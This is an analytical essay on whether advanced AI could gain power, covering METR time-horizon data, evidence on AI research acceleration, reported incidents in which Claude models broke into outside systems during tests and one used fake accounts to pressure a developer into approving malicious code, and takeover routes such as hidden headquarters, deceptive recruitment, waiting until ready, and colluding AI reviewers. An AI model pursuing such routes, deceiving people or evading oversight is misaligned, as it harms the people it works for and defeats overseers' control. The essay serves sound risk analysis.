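The best-known come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, testers give each model about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and fit a curve to the results:

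chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, h was about 12 hours. But the curve was so shallow that the model reached 80% success only on tasks of roughly an hour. Without the publicly available tasks, h fell to about 7 hours.

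Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November with longer and harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Time horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend held, time horizons would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in another 22 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

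The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

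Another problem with extrapolation is that equal proportional increases in task length can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting 2 minutes and tasks lasting 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The next tenfold increase could be easier or harder than the last.

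METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check. The models' results were less impressive on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

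One kind of research judgement has improved quickly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent carries out all the experiments, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared 20 models with the best expert attempt at each problem. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

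By this measure, frontier models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But final scores on the same problems have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. The efficiency result also matters for the second stage of the loop, because an AI that wastes fewer experiments can do more research with the same computers.

TasteVal gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test the separate skill of choosing one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to that skill in *TASTE*. They asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed a clear preference. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

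These weaknesses matter because the simple loop assumes that AI can do all the research. If people in a laboratory still have to choose the problems and catch the mistakes, they limit how fast the research can go, however many coding agents the laboratory runs.

Companies' records of their own work are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running models.

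Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such records with extrapolations from METR's tests. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research has unclear instructions and no answer key, and models evidently handle it much less well than the tests. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies, but I doubt these explain a factor of 33.

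### Whether progress has sped up

The later stages of the loop are harder to observe because outsiders rarely see inside laboratories, but METR was allowed a closer look at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR concluded that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

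Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson thinks the result rules out the most severe bottleneck theories, because extra labour roughly doubled the pace while the growth of computing power hadn't accelerated. That conclusion may be slightly premature. The bottom row of the table above also allows a doubling, but nothing beyond it, so the severe theory can be right only if Anthropic has already reached that limit. Whether the pace doubles again would be a much better test. Davidson says that shortages of computing power could still take effect later, and that some new algorithms may emerge only when laboratories train larger models. Overall, he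 thinks an explosion has become more likely but "could go either way".

Google's evidence suggested the opposite. In October, it published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's unusually high score to increased computing power and investment by the organisation.

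The steady index means that by October the loop wasn't yet accelerating progress at one of the leading laboratories. AI may still have contributed, because if ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs growing effort just to maintain its pace, and AI may have supplied it.

On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. He gave no measurements, so his remark doesn't overturn the October report. The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or AI may have been a major factor in progress that continued at its old pace.

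Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up on three widely used measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in both fields, so companies can train models on them by trial and error. The group warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up in the same way.

### What informed people expect

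People who follow this evidence closely still disagree by more than a decade about when superintelligence will arrive. In November 2026, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory. Earlier that year, Patel would have expected it to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also from November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

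Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts concern different events, so their dates aren't strictly comparable. But Christiano gives a higher probability to superintelligence by the end of 2027 than Erdil gives to such an explosion by the end of 2028. Erdil has long emphasised that research needs computers and experiments as well as thought, while Patel gives more weight to how suddenly AI overtook people in one field. More benchmarks like the current ones may not settle their disagreement, because both already accept that AI is improving quickly on tasks with clear answers.

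### From measured progress to a general gap

An AI slightly better than the best expert in every field would still lack the enormous lead that many takeover arguments assume. To argue from the 2026 evidence that an AI would gain that lead, someone would need to show that AI can choose research directions and tell good proposals from bad ones, which models still do worse than people. Research would also have to keep accelerating well past the first doubling of its pace on the computers available. Even then, ten doublings of software efficiency might produce vastly better strategists, or they might only produce a thousand times as many copies of one that makes the same mistakes.

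Researchers have also not yet shown that progress in programming and mathematics carries over to persuasion, negotiation and military planning, where feedback is slower and less clear. A negotiation between governments may take years, and even then the two sides may disagree about who got the better deal.

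## How capability would become power in the world

An AI that surpassed people at everything, including negotiation, would have only capability, the first of the five links to lasting power. It would still need access and resources, physical means, a way past the people who tried to stop it and a way to keep what it won. It might take these things against people's wishes, or people might hand them over because the AI was useful. A locked armoury would make it harder for an AI to seize weapons, but wouldn't prevent the owner from giving it access.

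The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for distinguishing capability from power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and say that AI's effects depend on power rather than intelligence. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram in their essay that compares two accounts of how people might lose control of AI. In one, greater capability inevitably leads to greater power, while in the other, moving from capability to power is a separate step that institutions, incentives and regulation can block. Narayanan discussed the essay in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

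The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it doesn't establish how strong the barriers are. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so they don't try to describe a world beyond the advanced AI they have in mind. Someone who expects a superintelligence can accept the distinction and still think that capability would quickly bring power.

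Luuk divides the step further into knowledge of what to do, then control (access and authorisation), then competence (the ability to use that access effectively). Whether knowledge turns into control depends largely on whether the AI has to pass several deliberate, independently confirmed checks or can gain control in one step. A few of these checks failed in 2026.

### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.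 Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. This time the testers had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, access to the internet, and it took a series of unauthorised actions there. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

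In these cases, models well short of superintelligence got into systems without the owners' permission. In the British case, the model also tried to get past a human check by pretending to be several people. This is good evidence that an AI could reach outside computers, so takeover arguments that assume such access need to defend that assumption less than they did a year earlier.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about the other links. People supplied the computers, the task and, by accident or on purpose, the internet connection. A model that breaks into a company's network during a test hasn't shown that it could pay for its own servers, keep running after its developers noticed or acquire anything physical. Recklessness in completing a task also doesn't show that a model is gathering resources for a plan of its own.

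The record on detection is mixed. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August, because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some of the tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would need about 380 years of full-time work, so Anthropic could search on this scale only by relying on the model it was investigating.

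Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. If they noticed, their good behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would act outside tests.

In September, Amodei warned that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports the warning but worries more about people using AI to oppress other people. An AI that controlled the whole internet would have enormous access, but it wouldn't have an army.

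### Three ways to get an army

Jake Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company, doubts that break-ins of this kind are the first stage of a military takeover. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) describes three ways an AI might gain hard power. It could take control of weapons that armed forces already have, build its own, or persuade or threaten those forces into not fighting.

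The size and age of existing forces make the first way difficult. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad in some 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate and guard most of this equipment, and most of it isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

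An AI could command such a force only after the armed forces had replaced much of their equipment with machines that an AI can operate, and militaries replace equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, long after the machine guns of the First World War had made mounted troops obsolete. The system for commanding American nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it almost 40 years later.

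These examples come mostly from peacetime, when delays did little harm. Armed forces can change much faster when they are losing people. American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft between 1940 and 1945, and Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, up from very few before the Russian invasion. An AI also wouldn't need to control every rifle if it controlled the weapons that decided battles.

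Steckler says that today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI rather than the most capable general models. That may be changing. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Russia Now Using Fully AI-Controlled Drones to Kill Ukrainian Civilians* that, according to Ukrainian commanders, an experimental AI system flies some Russian drones without a pilot. Crews still have to prepare and launch drones.

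*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if an army no longer needed human crews, a cyberattack could give the attacker command of it. Someone who hacks an ordinary tank's computer still needs a crew to drive the tank. The attacker might be an AI, a foreign state, an insider at the company that built the system or a politician staging a coup.

Armies also depend on civilian networks for fuel, food and spare parts, so an AI that controlled those networks could weaken an army without touching its weapons. In 2017, malware disabled most of the computers at the shipping company Maersk and disrupted ports around the world. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, with help from people who knew what had gone wrong and suppliers who could still send new machines. An AI that wanted to do lasting damage would also have to attack the people and suppliers needed for repairs.

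Steckler's third way would avoid the weapons. The AI might deceive or threaten a leader into ordering the troops to stand down, or gain control of something so dangerous that nobody dared to resist, such as a nuclear arsenal. Such an order worked in August 1945, when millions of Japanese soldiers laid down their arms because the emperor told them to, after a group of officers had tried and failed to stop his announcement. But soldiers have to accept the order as legitimate. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament. Troops who suspected that an AI was behind an order would have a strong reason to disobey.

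Steckler concedes that an AI might overcome any one of the obstacles but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them. This reasoning is sound, but how far it lowers the probability depends on whether the obstacles are independent. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of getting past each of four obstacles. If the chances are independent, it gets past all four about 6% of the time. But if all four depend mainly on one thing, such as whether the armed forces have already automated, the overall chance could be close to 50%. The AI might also try a second way if the first failed, provided nobody had shut it down.

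Powerful weapons don't guarantee the result their owner wants. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that American air power failed in the war on Iran despite help from AI.

### Building a separate arsenal

The second way is for an AI to manufacture its own weapons, in factories that it builds, takes over or persuades people to run. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) thinks that forecasters badly underestimate how hard this would be. Kaveh complains that those who predict human extinction write tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh has always assumed that a machine could be better than the best people, but objects that these forecasters treat the physical world like a computer that can be hacked,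 as if an AI could copy the world's supply chains overnight or prepare a simultaneous attack on every continent without anyone noticing.

Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, in which a superintelligence called Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030, when its factories and solar panels have spread so far that people are in the way. The complaint about supply chains doesn't quite fit this scenario, because governments help AIs build the robot economy over years and the AIs don't need to copy anything overnight. A critic can instead dispute how fast that economy would grow.

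Going from a million robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if the number doubles every year and two and a half years if it doubles every three months. In the early 2000s, during one of the fastest industrial expansions in history, China took about four years to double its steel output. Robots that work all day and build more robots might double much faster, but a forecaster has to explain how much faster and why.

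The amount of material needed is probably a smaller problem than Kaveh suggests, at least for the robots. A billion robots of 70 kilograms each would weigh 70 million tonnes, less than 4% of the steel the world makes in a year. Motors, chips and the machines that make them are much scarcer than steel. Covering the prairies with factories would take far more material, but an AI that could do that would already have won.

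Keeping a biological weapon secret may be harder than building one. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) points out that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary technology while leaving the defenders with almost none. A biological weapon could hardly spread round the world unnoticed if routine genetic sequencing caught new viruses early, and better protection against airborne infection could stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, from spreading. By 2030 the civilisation in the scenario is developing tiny robots and vast fleets of solar panels in space, so it should be able to afford these defences.

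This is a strong reply if people can build the defences themselves or have AI systems they can trust. In *AI 2027*, though, the systems people would ask to build the detectors are the ones planning the attack. The same technical progress helps defenders only if they control some of it.

An AI that wants to survive also has to delay any attack until it can run mines, chip factories and power stations without people, even if it already has a weapon. People might discover its plans while it waits.

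### Strength in numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky gives the sceptics a different reply, which relies on the number of AIs and requires no extraordinary inventions. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for one year.

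Three hundred million copies of an AI system would be more than 100 for every member of the US armed forces, including reservists, and equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do anything a person can do while working from home on a computer. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power and nothing else changed, there would still be 30 million. Amodei gets a similar result with fewer, faster copies. He expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Five million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 250 million people, though Amodei says they might be slowed down by the response time of the physical world.

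Having 300 million copies would help an AI overcome some obstacles much more than others. It would hardly help with a tank that has no internet connection, because the copies couldn't operate it remotely. It would help the AI earn money. Hundreds of millions of new programmers would push down programming wages, and traders can't all profit at one another's expense. But if each copy earned only $1,000 a year beyond the cost of running it, together they would make $300 billion a year, roughly a third of US defence spending.

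Having many copies would also help the AIs persuade people, because they could study and contact a great many of them. Karnofsky expects them to recruit human allies with deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. But if an AI asks 100 people for help and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only 0.6%. An AI would do better with a few carefully chosen allies, or with helpers who never learn whom they are working for, and in both cases choosing well matters more than having hundreds of millions of copies.

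The greatest difficulty is where to run the copies. Karnofsky accepts that most of the servers are in a few places, which people could attack or shut down. The AIs would therefore need the headquarters he describes, where they could safely run servers and build robots. If they couldn't hide one behind a human owner, they might pretend to work for their company while using its servers for themselves. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

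A small headquarters is easier to hide but holds fewer copies. Running 300 million copies at once under Karnofsky's assumptions would take about 30 million chips of the kind that leading AI companies used in 2023. Those chips would consume more than 20 gigawatts, about as much as 20 large nuclear reactors produce. More efficient chips would reduce that power consumption a good deal, especially by 2036, the date he assumes. But a hidden site with a hundredth of the computing power would run only about 3 million copies, which is a large research organisation rather than a rival civilisation. To keep all 300 million copies running, the AIs would have to remain in data centres that people know about.

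Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doesn't think they would be enough. He compares the AIs to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks and rise up when they see that others will join them. He also isn't reassured that many companies and countries would have their own AIs, because those AIs might side with the other AIs.

Karnofsky doesn't think keeping AI scarce would remove the danger either. If people ran only a few human-level systems, an AI that escaped could rent cheap computers and copy itself with little competition. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". But the number of copies would grow from a small start, so people would have longer to notice.

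By default, however, Karnofsky expects people to give AIs most of their power, by running huge numbers of them and putting them in control of companies, robots and weapons. A cautious AI might also prefer to gain power this way. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* observes that classic arguments assume an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choice is much more complicated, because it has to compare a risky takeover attempt with what it could get by behaving well, including more control that people give it freely.

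### Power that people hand over

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay in a series that reflects only its individual authors' views, argues that people will give AI control of important systems "willingly and enthusiastically". Researchers once debated how tightly companies would isolate an advanced AI, and whether they would let it do more than exchange text with a few trusted staff. Companies then connected their models to the internet and let them write and run code because this was useful.

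The essay adds that the AI most able to threaten humanity will probably be the one that performs best at the widest range of tasks. People will also want to use that AI the most, so it is likely to be running parts of the economy before anyone considers it a threat.

Competition discourages caution. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One has a team that tries to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other simply follows them and can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm earns far more. Anyone who insists on understanding an AI's plans loses much of the benefit of an AI that plans better than people do.

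But competition also punishes recklessness. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and the firm soon lost its independence. Other firms learn from losses like that to check their systems, but they can learn this way only from failures that happen early and are easy to see. An AI that behaved well until it had enough control would cause no such failures.

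Reliance then makes it harder to go back. In another of MIRI's examples, a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to 200. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a standard everyone had recently accepted, but it would now look like letting 100 people die every week. The essay also describes how, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, and the president instead asked people to dim their lights for a minute.

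The Edison story shows how people react to an expensive gesture, which may not predict how they would react to an emergency. On 11 September 2001, American authorities grounded civilian aircraft within a few hours. In 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks. But people were already dying in both cases, and the essay argues that the danger from AI would stay ambiguous until it was too late, with respectable experts arguing at every stage that one more step would be safe. So a shutdown is possible but requires a warning that most people believe.

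Cotra adds a reason why even reluctant people might hand over power to AI. In *Could a company overpower nations* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already depend on it to find and repair security flaws fast enough. Auditors may need it to spot AI-assisted fraud, and eventually every army may need it to defend against the others. Refusing AI could then mean losing a war, as well as forgoing benefits such as saving more patients in hospitals.

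She then considers what happens if AI research speeds itself up and one company gets far ahead. Other institutions and other companies' AIs might all be unable to defend against its systems. In her example, people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. If the AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, a government that used it would in effect employ double agents throughout. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the same danger in AI workforces that obey only a few leaders, in loyalties hidden inside AI systems and in exclusive access to the best models. It warns that coups using AI could happen even in established democracies. Dependence on AI could therefore put either the AI or its owner in power.

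Handing over power changes each of the later links:

| Link | If an AI seizes power | If people hand it over |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | It must break in, or earn money and hide it | Owners connect it to their systems and pay for its computers |
| Physical, economic or military means | Existing weapons need crews, and new ones need factories | Armies and companies buy machines that it can operate |
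| Detection and response | Preparations may give it away | Ordinary use attracts no attention, and switching it off is expensive |
| Holding the result | It must keep industry running without willing workers | Industry already runs with its help, though people may still do essential work |

### Speed, substitutes and common purpose

The handover argument avoids most of Steckler's obstacles but needs premises of its own. One is that people will come to depend on AI before they learn how to control it or find out that they can't.

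Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take a long time, because inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them and adopting those products each have their own speed limits. They expect large economic effects to take decades. The early history of electricity fits this pattern. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't reach half until about 1920, after manufacturers had redesigned their buildings and production lines.

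Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a more urgent tone. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They argue that some of the industry's chief executives and some of its fiercest critics both treat superintelligence as so powerful that such limits don't matter.

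They don't treat the limits as fixed, either. If AI discovers drugs quickly but clinical trials remain slow, they ask what prevents faster trials, and whether computer simulations or different rules could help. This work is useful to anyone who wants the benefits of AI, and faster drug approval would be good for patients. But removing a bottleneck also removes a delay that protects people, which would be more worrying if the product were a weapon that needed no crew.

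So far, AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has outpaced them in almost every way, including its makers' revenue growth, and the essay suggests ten years as a naive median estimate for its spread. One reason it might take less time is that AI can help organisations adopt it, unlike electric motors.

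Figures on use can mislead, though, because people can use something without depending on it. More than a billion people use AI, but many of them could stop tomorrow with only some inconvenience. The handover argument is about cases like the hospital, where stopping would do serious harm, and user counts don't measure how common such cases are. A better measure would be how well an organisation performs for a week without its AI.

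The effect of adoption speed depends on how fast AI progresses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a future in which capability rises quickly inside laboratories while the rest of the economy barely changes. Outsiders would have little idea what the AI could do. But the AI would have been given little control, so it would have to seize power and would face the obstacles that Steckler describes. If capability rises gradually and people adopt each improvement quickly, the systems they come to depend on may be much weaker than a superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even limited systems can be hard to control when people use them on a large enough scale or for important enough decisions.

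Dependence on AI in general also gives no particular AI much power as long as its users can switch to another. A company that can replace one supplier's model with another's can still bargain. The leading companies' models are now close enough in ability to make switching practical, and the MIRI essay notes that AI itself is making it cheaper. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with an outside body verifying both. The first requirement would prevent a company from keeping its best system to itself, but it would also spread powerful AI more widely and speed up adoption.

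The alternatives may disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that humans could lose authority over armed forces so gradually that they don't notice until it is gone. The paper calls for research on which skills people should keep because they are still better at them than AI, and on the point beyond which people can't recover control.

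The least certain premise is that the AIs would act together. A thousand AI systems running a thousand institutions would have great combined power, but none could rule without the others' cooperation. Companies and ministries already depend on millions of people who have enormous combined power but rarely share a plan. Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs would coordinate. Cotra gives a reason to expect this. Companies train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the same training flaws could turn many of them against human control. American and Chinese military AIs might then cooperate against both governments even if they wanted different things.

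The AIs would still have to find one another, agree on terms and trust one another not to report the plan. Fearon's commitment problem applies to AIs as much as to states, since the strongest of them could break its promises after a victory. Copies of a single model could cooperate more easily, because they may have the same goals and be able to predict one another's behaviour. AIs are therefore most likely to share a purpose when one company supplies nearly everyone, which is also when people have the fewest alternatives.

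Luuk's independent checks work much less well if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers examine every important action an AI proposes, and each has an 80% chance of catching a harmful one. If their mistakes are independent, a harmful action gets past all three only 0.8% of the time. If all three are copies of the same model and overlook the same things, that rises to 20%, and two of the reviewers add nothing. If the copies also side with the AI they are reviewing, every harmful action gets past them.

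## What a full account of the path would contain

Anyone estimating an AI's chance of gaining power first has to name the steps on the path and describe them well enough for other people to dispute them. They can't treat the steps as independent, because success at one changes the odds at the next. For example, three reviewers who make the same mistakes are hardly better than one, since an AI that gets past the first will probably get past the others.

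### Six questions about a route to domination

Pimpale's six questions from *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* are a good starting point. They cover whether a route is plausible, what technology and materials it needs, how it could be countered, who could use it, and how long that actor would need to control the AI. The answers can rule out many actors. For example, anyone who can't get enriched uranium or plutonium can't build a nuclear weapon, while a cyberattack needs only a computer.

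Pimpale uses "breakout time" to mean how long the actor must control the AI. A rogue employee might control a company's AI for a few hours, and officers staging a coup might control it for a few days. Neither could use a route that takes years to build. Pimpale estimates that disarming a nuclear rival would take two to five years, so that route is realistic only for someone whose control of the AI is already secure.

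Pimpale also distinguishes public capabilities from covert ones. A public capability still works when rivals know about it, so its owner may get what it wants just by threatening to use it. A covert capability, such as a drone swarm that an AI company has hidden from its government, works only while it stays secret, so its owner can't threaten anyone with it and can gain from it only by using it.

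Listing known routes can still be useful even though a superintelligence could find one that nobody has imagined. Pimpale gives two reasons to expect that the first decisive technology will be a familiar one. An early superintelligence will probably reach the technologies that people already foresee before it invents stranger ones. And an actor with one workable route has reason to use it immediately, because a rival might catch up. The second reason applies only if there are rivals, since an AI far ahead of everyone else could wait for something better.

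The six questions are about a route as a whole, so a single answer about its plausibility can hide a weak step. For each of the five links, a fuller account would state who acts, with what resources, in how much time, who could notice, how they would respond, how likely the step is if the earlier ones have succeeded, and what observation would count against it.

The table below shows what this might look like for Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs working for a company set up a hidden headquarters with their own servers and robots. The entries are illustrations, not forecasts.

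| Link | Who acts, and with what | Time | Who could notice, and what they could do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The company's staff and AIs, with its data centres | One to three years | The company and outside evaluators could delay training | Research doubles in speed once and gets no faster |
| Access and resources | Copies of the AI, with permissions and money from ordinary work | Months | Security staff and banks could revoke permissions and freeze accounts | In exercises, investigators find hidden accounts within days |
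| Physical, economic or military means | Builders and suppliers who don't know their customer | Years | Power companies and inspectors could visit the site | Sellers of essential parts check who their buyers are |
| Detection and response | The AIs, against police and armed forces | Hours to weeks | Governments could cut the power or seize the site | In exercises, officials close such a site within a day |
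| Holding the result | The AIs, with robots and captured industry | Decades | Surviving people and rival AIs could resist | Automated mines and chip factories still stop without people |

The last column makes an account easier to test. If someone says that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was ready to act, then good behaviour can't count for much against the theory. Claims about the AI's motives may therefore be hard to check, but an account that also includes physical steps, such as building factories, gives people more to check.

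The table has no column for probability. That is the hardest entry to fill in, and researchers have tried several methods.

### Fault trees

Engineers who study nuclear power stations use fault trees to work out how an accident could happen. A fault tree begins with an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and branches down into the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events joined below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If two independent events each have a 50% chance, the outcome has a 25% chance with an AND gate and a 75% chance with an OR gate.

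Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree whose top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build an AI that can start this process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
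5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

If any condition is missing, this kind of catastrophe can't happen, so the tree helps people decide where to put safeguards. For example, Barrett and Baum consider review boards that could stop risky projects, and AIs that prevent other AIs from gaining a decisive advantage. They list deterrence as a separate condition, although Bostrom argued that nothing could deter an AI with such an advantage. A reader who disagrees with Bostrom can therefore see where the disagreement affects the result.

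But the third condition covers most of the path to power. Barrett and Baum define containment as anything that stops an AI from becoming a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. By that definition, if containment fails, the AI already has that advantage. The tree has branches for different kinds of takeoff and for escape from confinement, but none for getting money, factories or an army.

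The choice between AND and OR gates also affects the estimated risk. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail or if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as requiring both failures. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, the first version would give a 75% chance that containment fails, and the second would give 25%.

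They assign no probabilities, because many of the quantities are very uncertain and estimating them properly would take a lot more research. Their tree also leaves out how long each event takes. It can show that people must fail to contain the AI, but not whether they would have an hour or five years to try to contain it.

### Pathway models

A pathway model traces a danger forward in time rather than backwards from the disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* draws one for each of six dangers, from hazard to harm. The biological and cyber pathways contain several recognisable steps, and the paper marks where safeguards could interrupt them.

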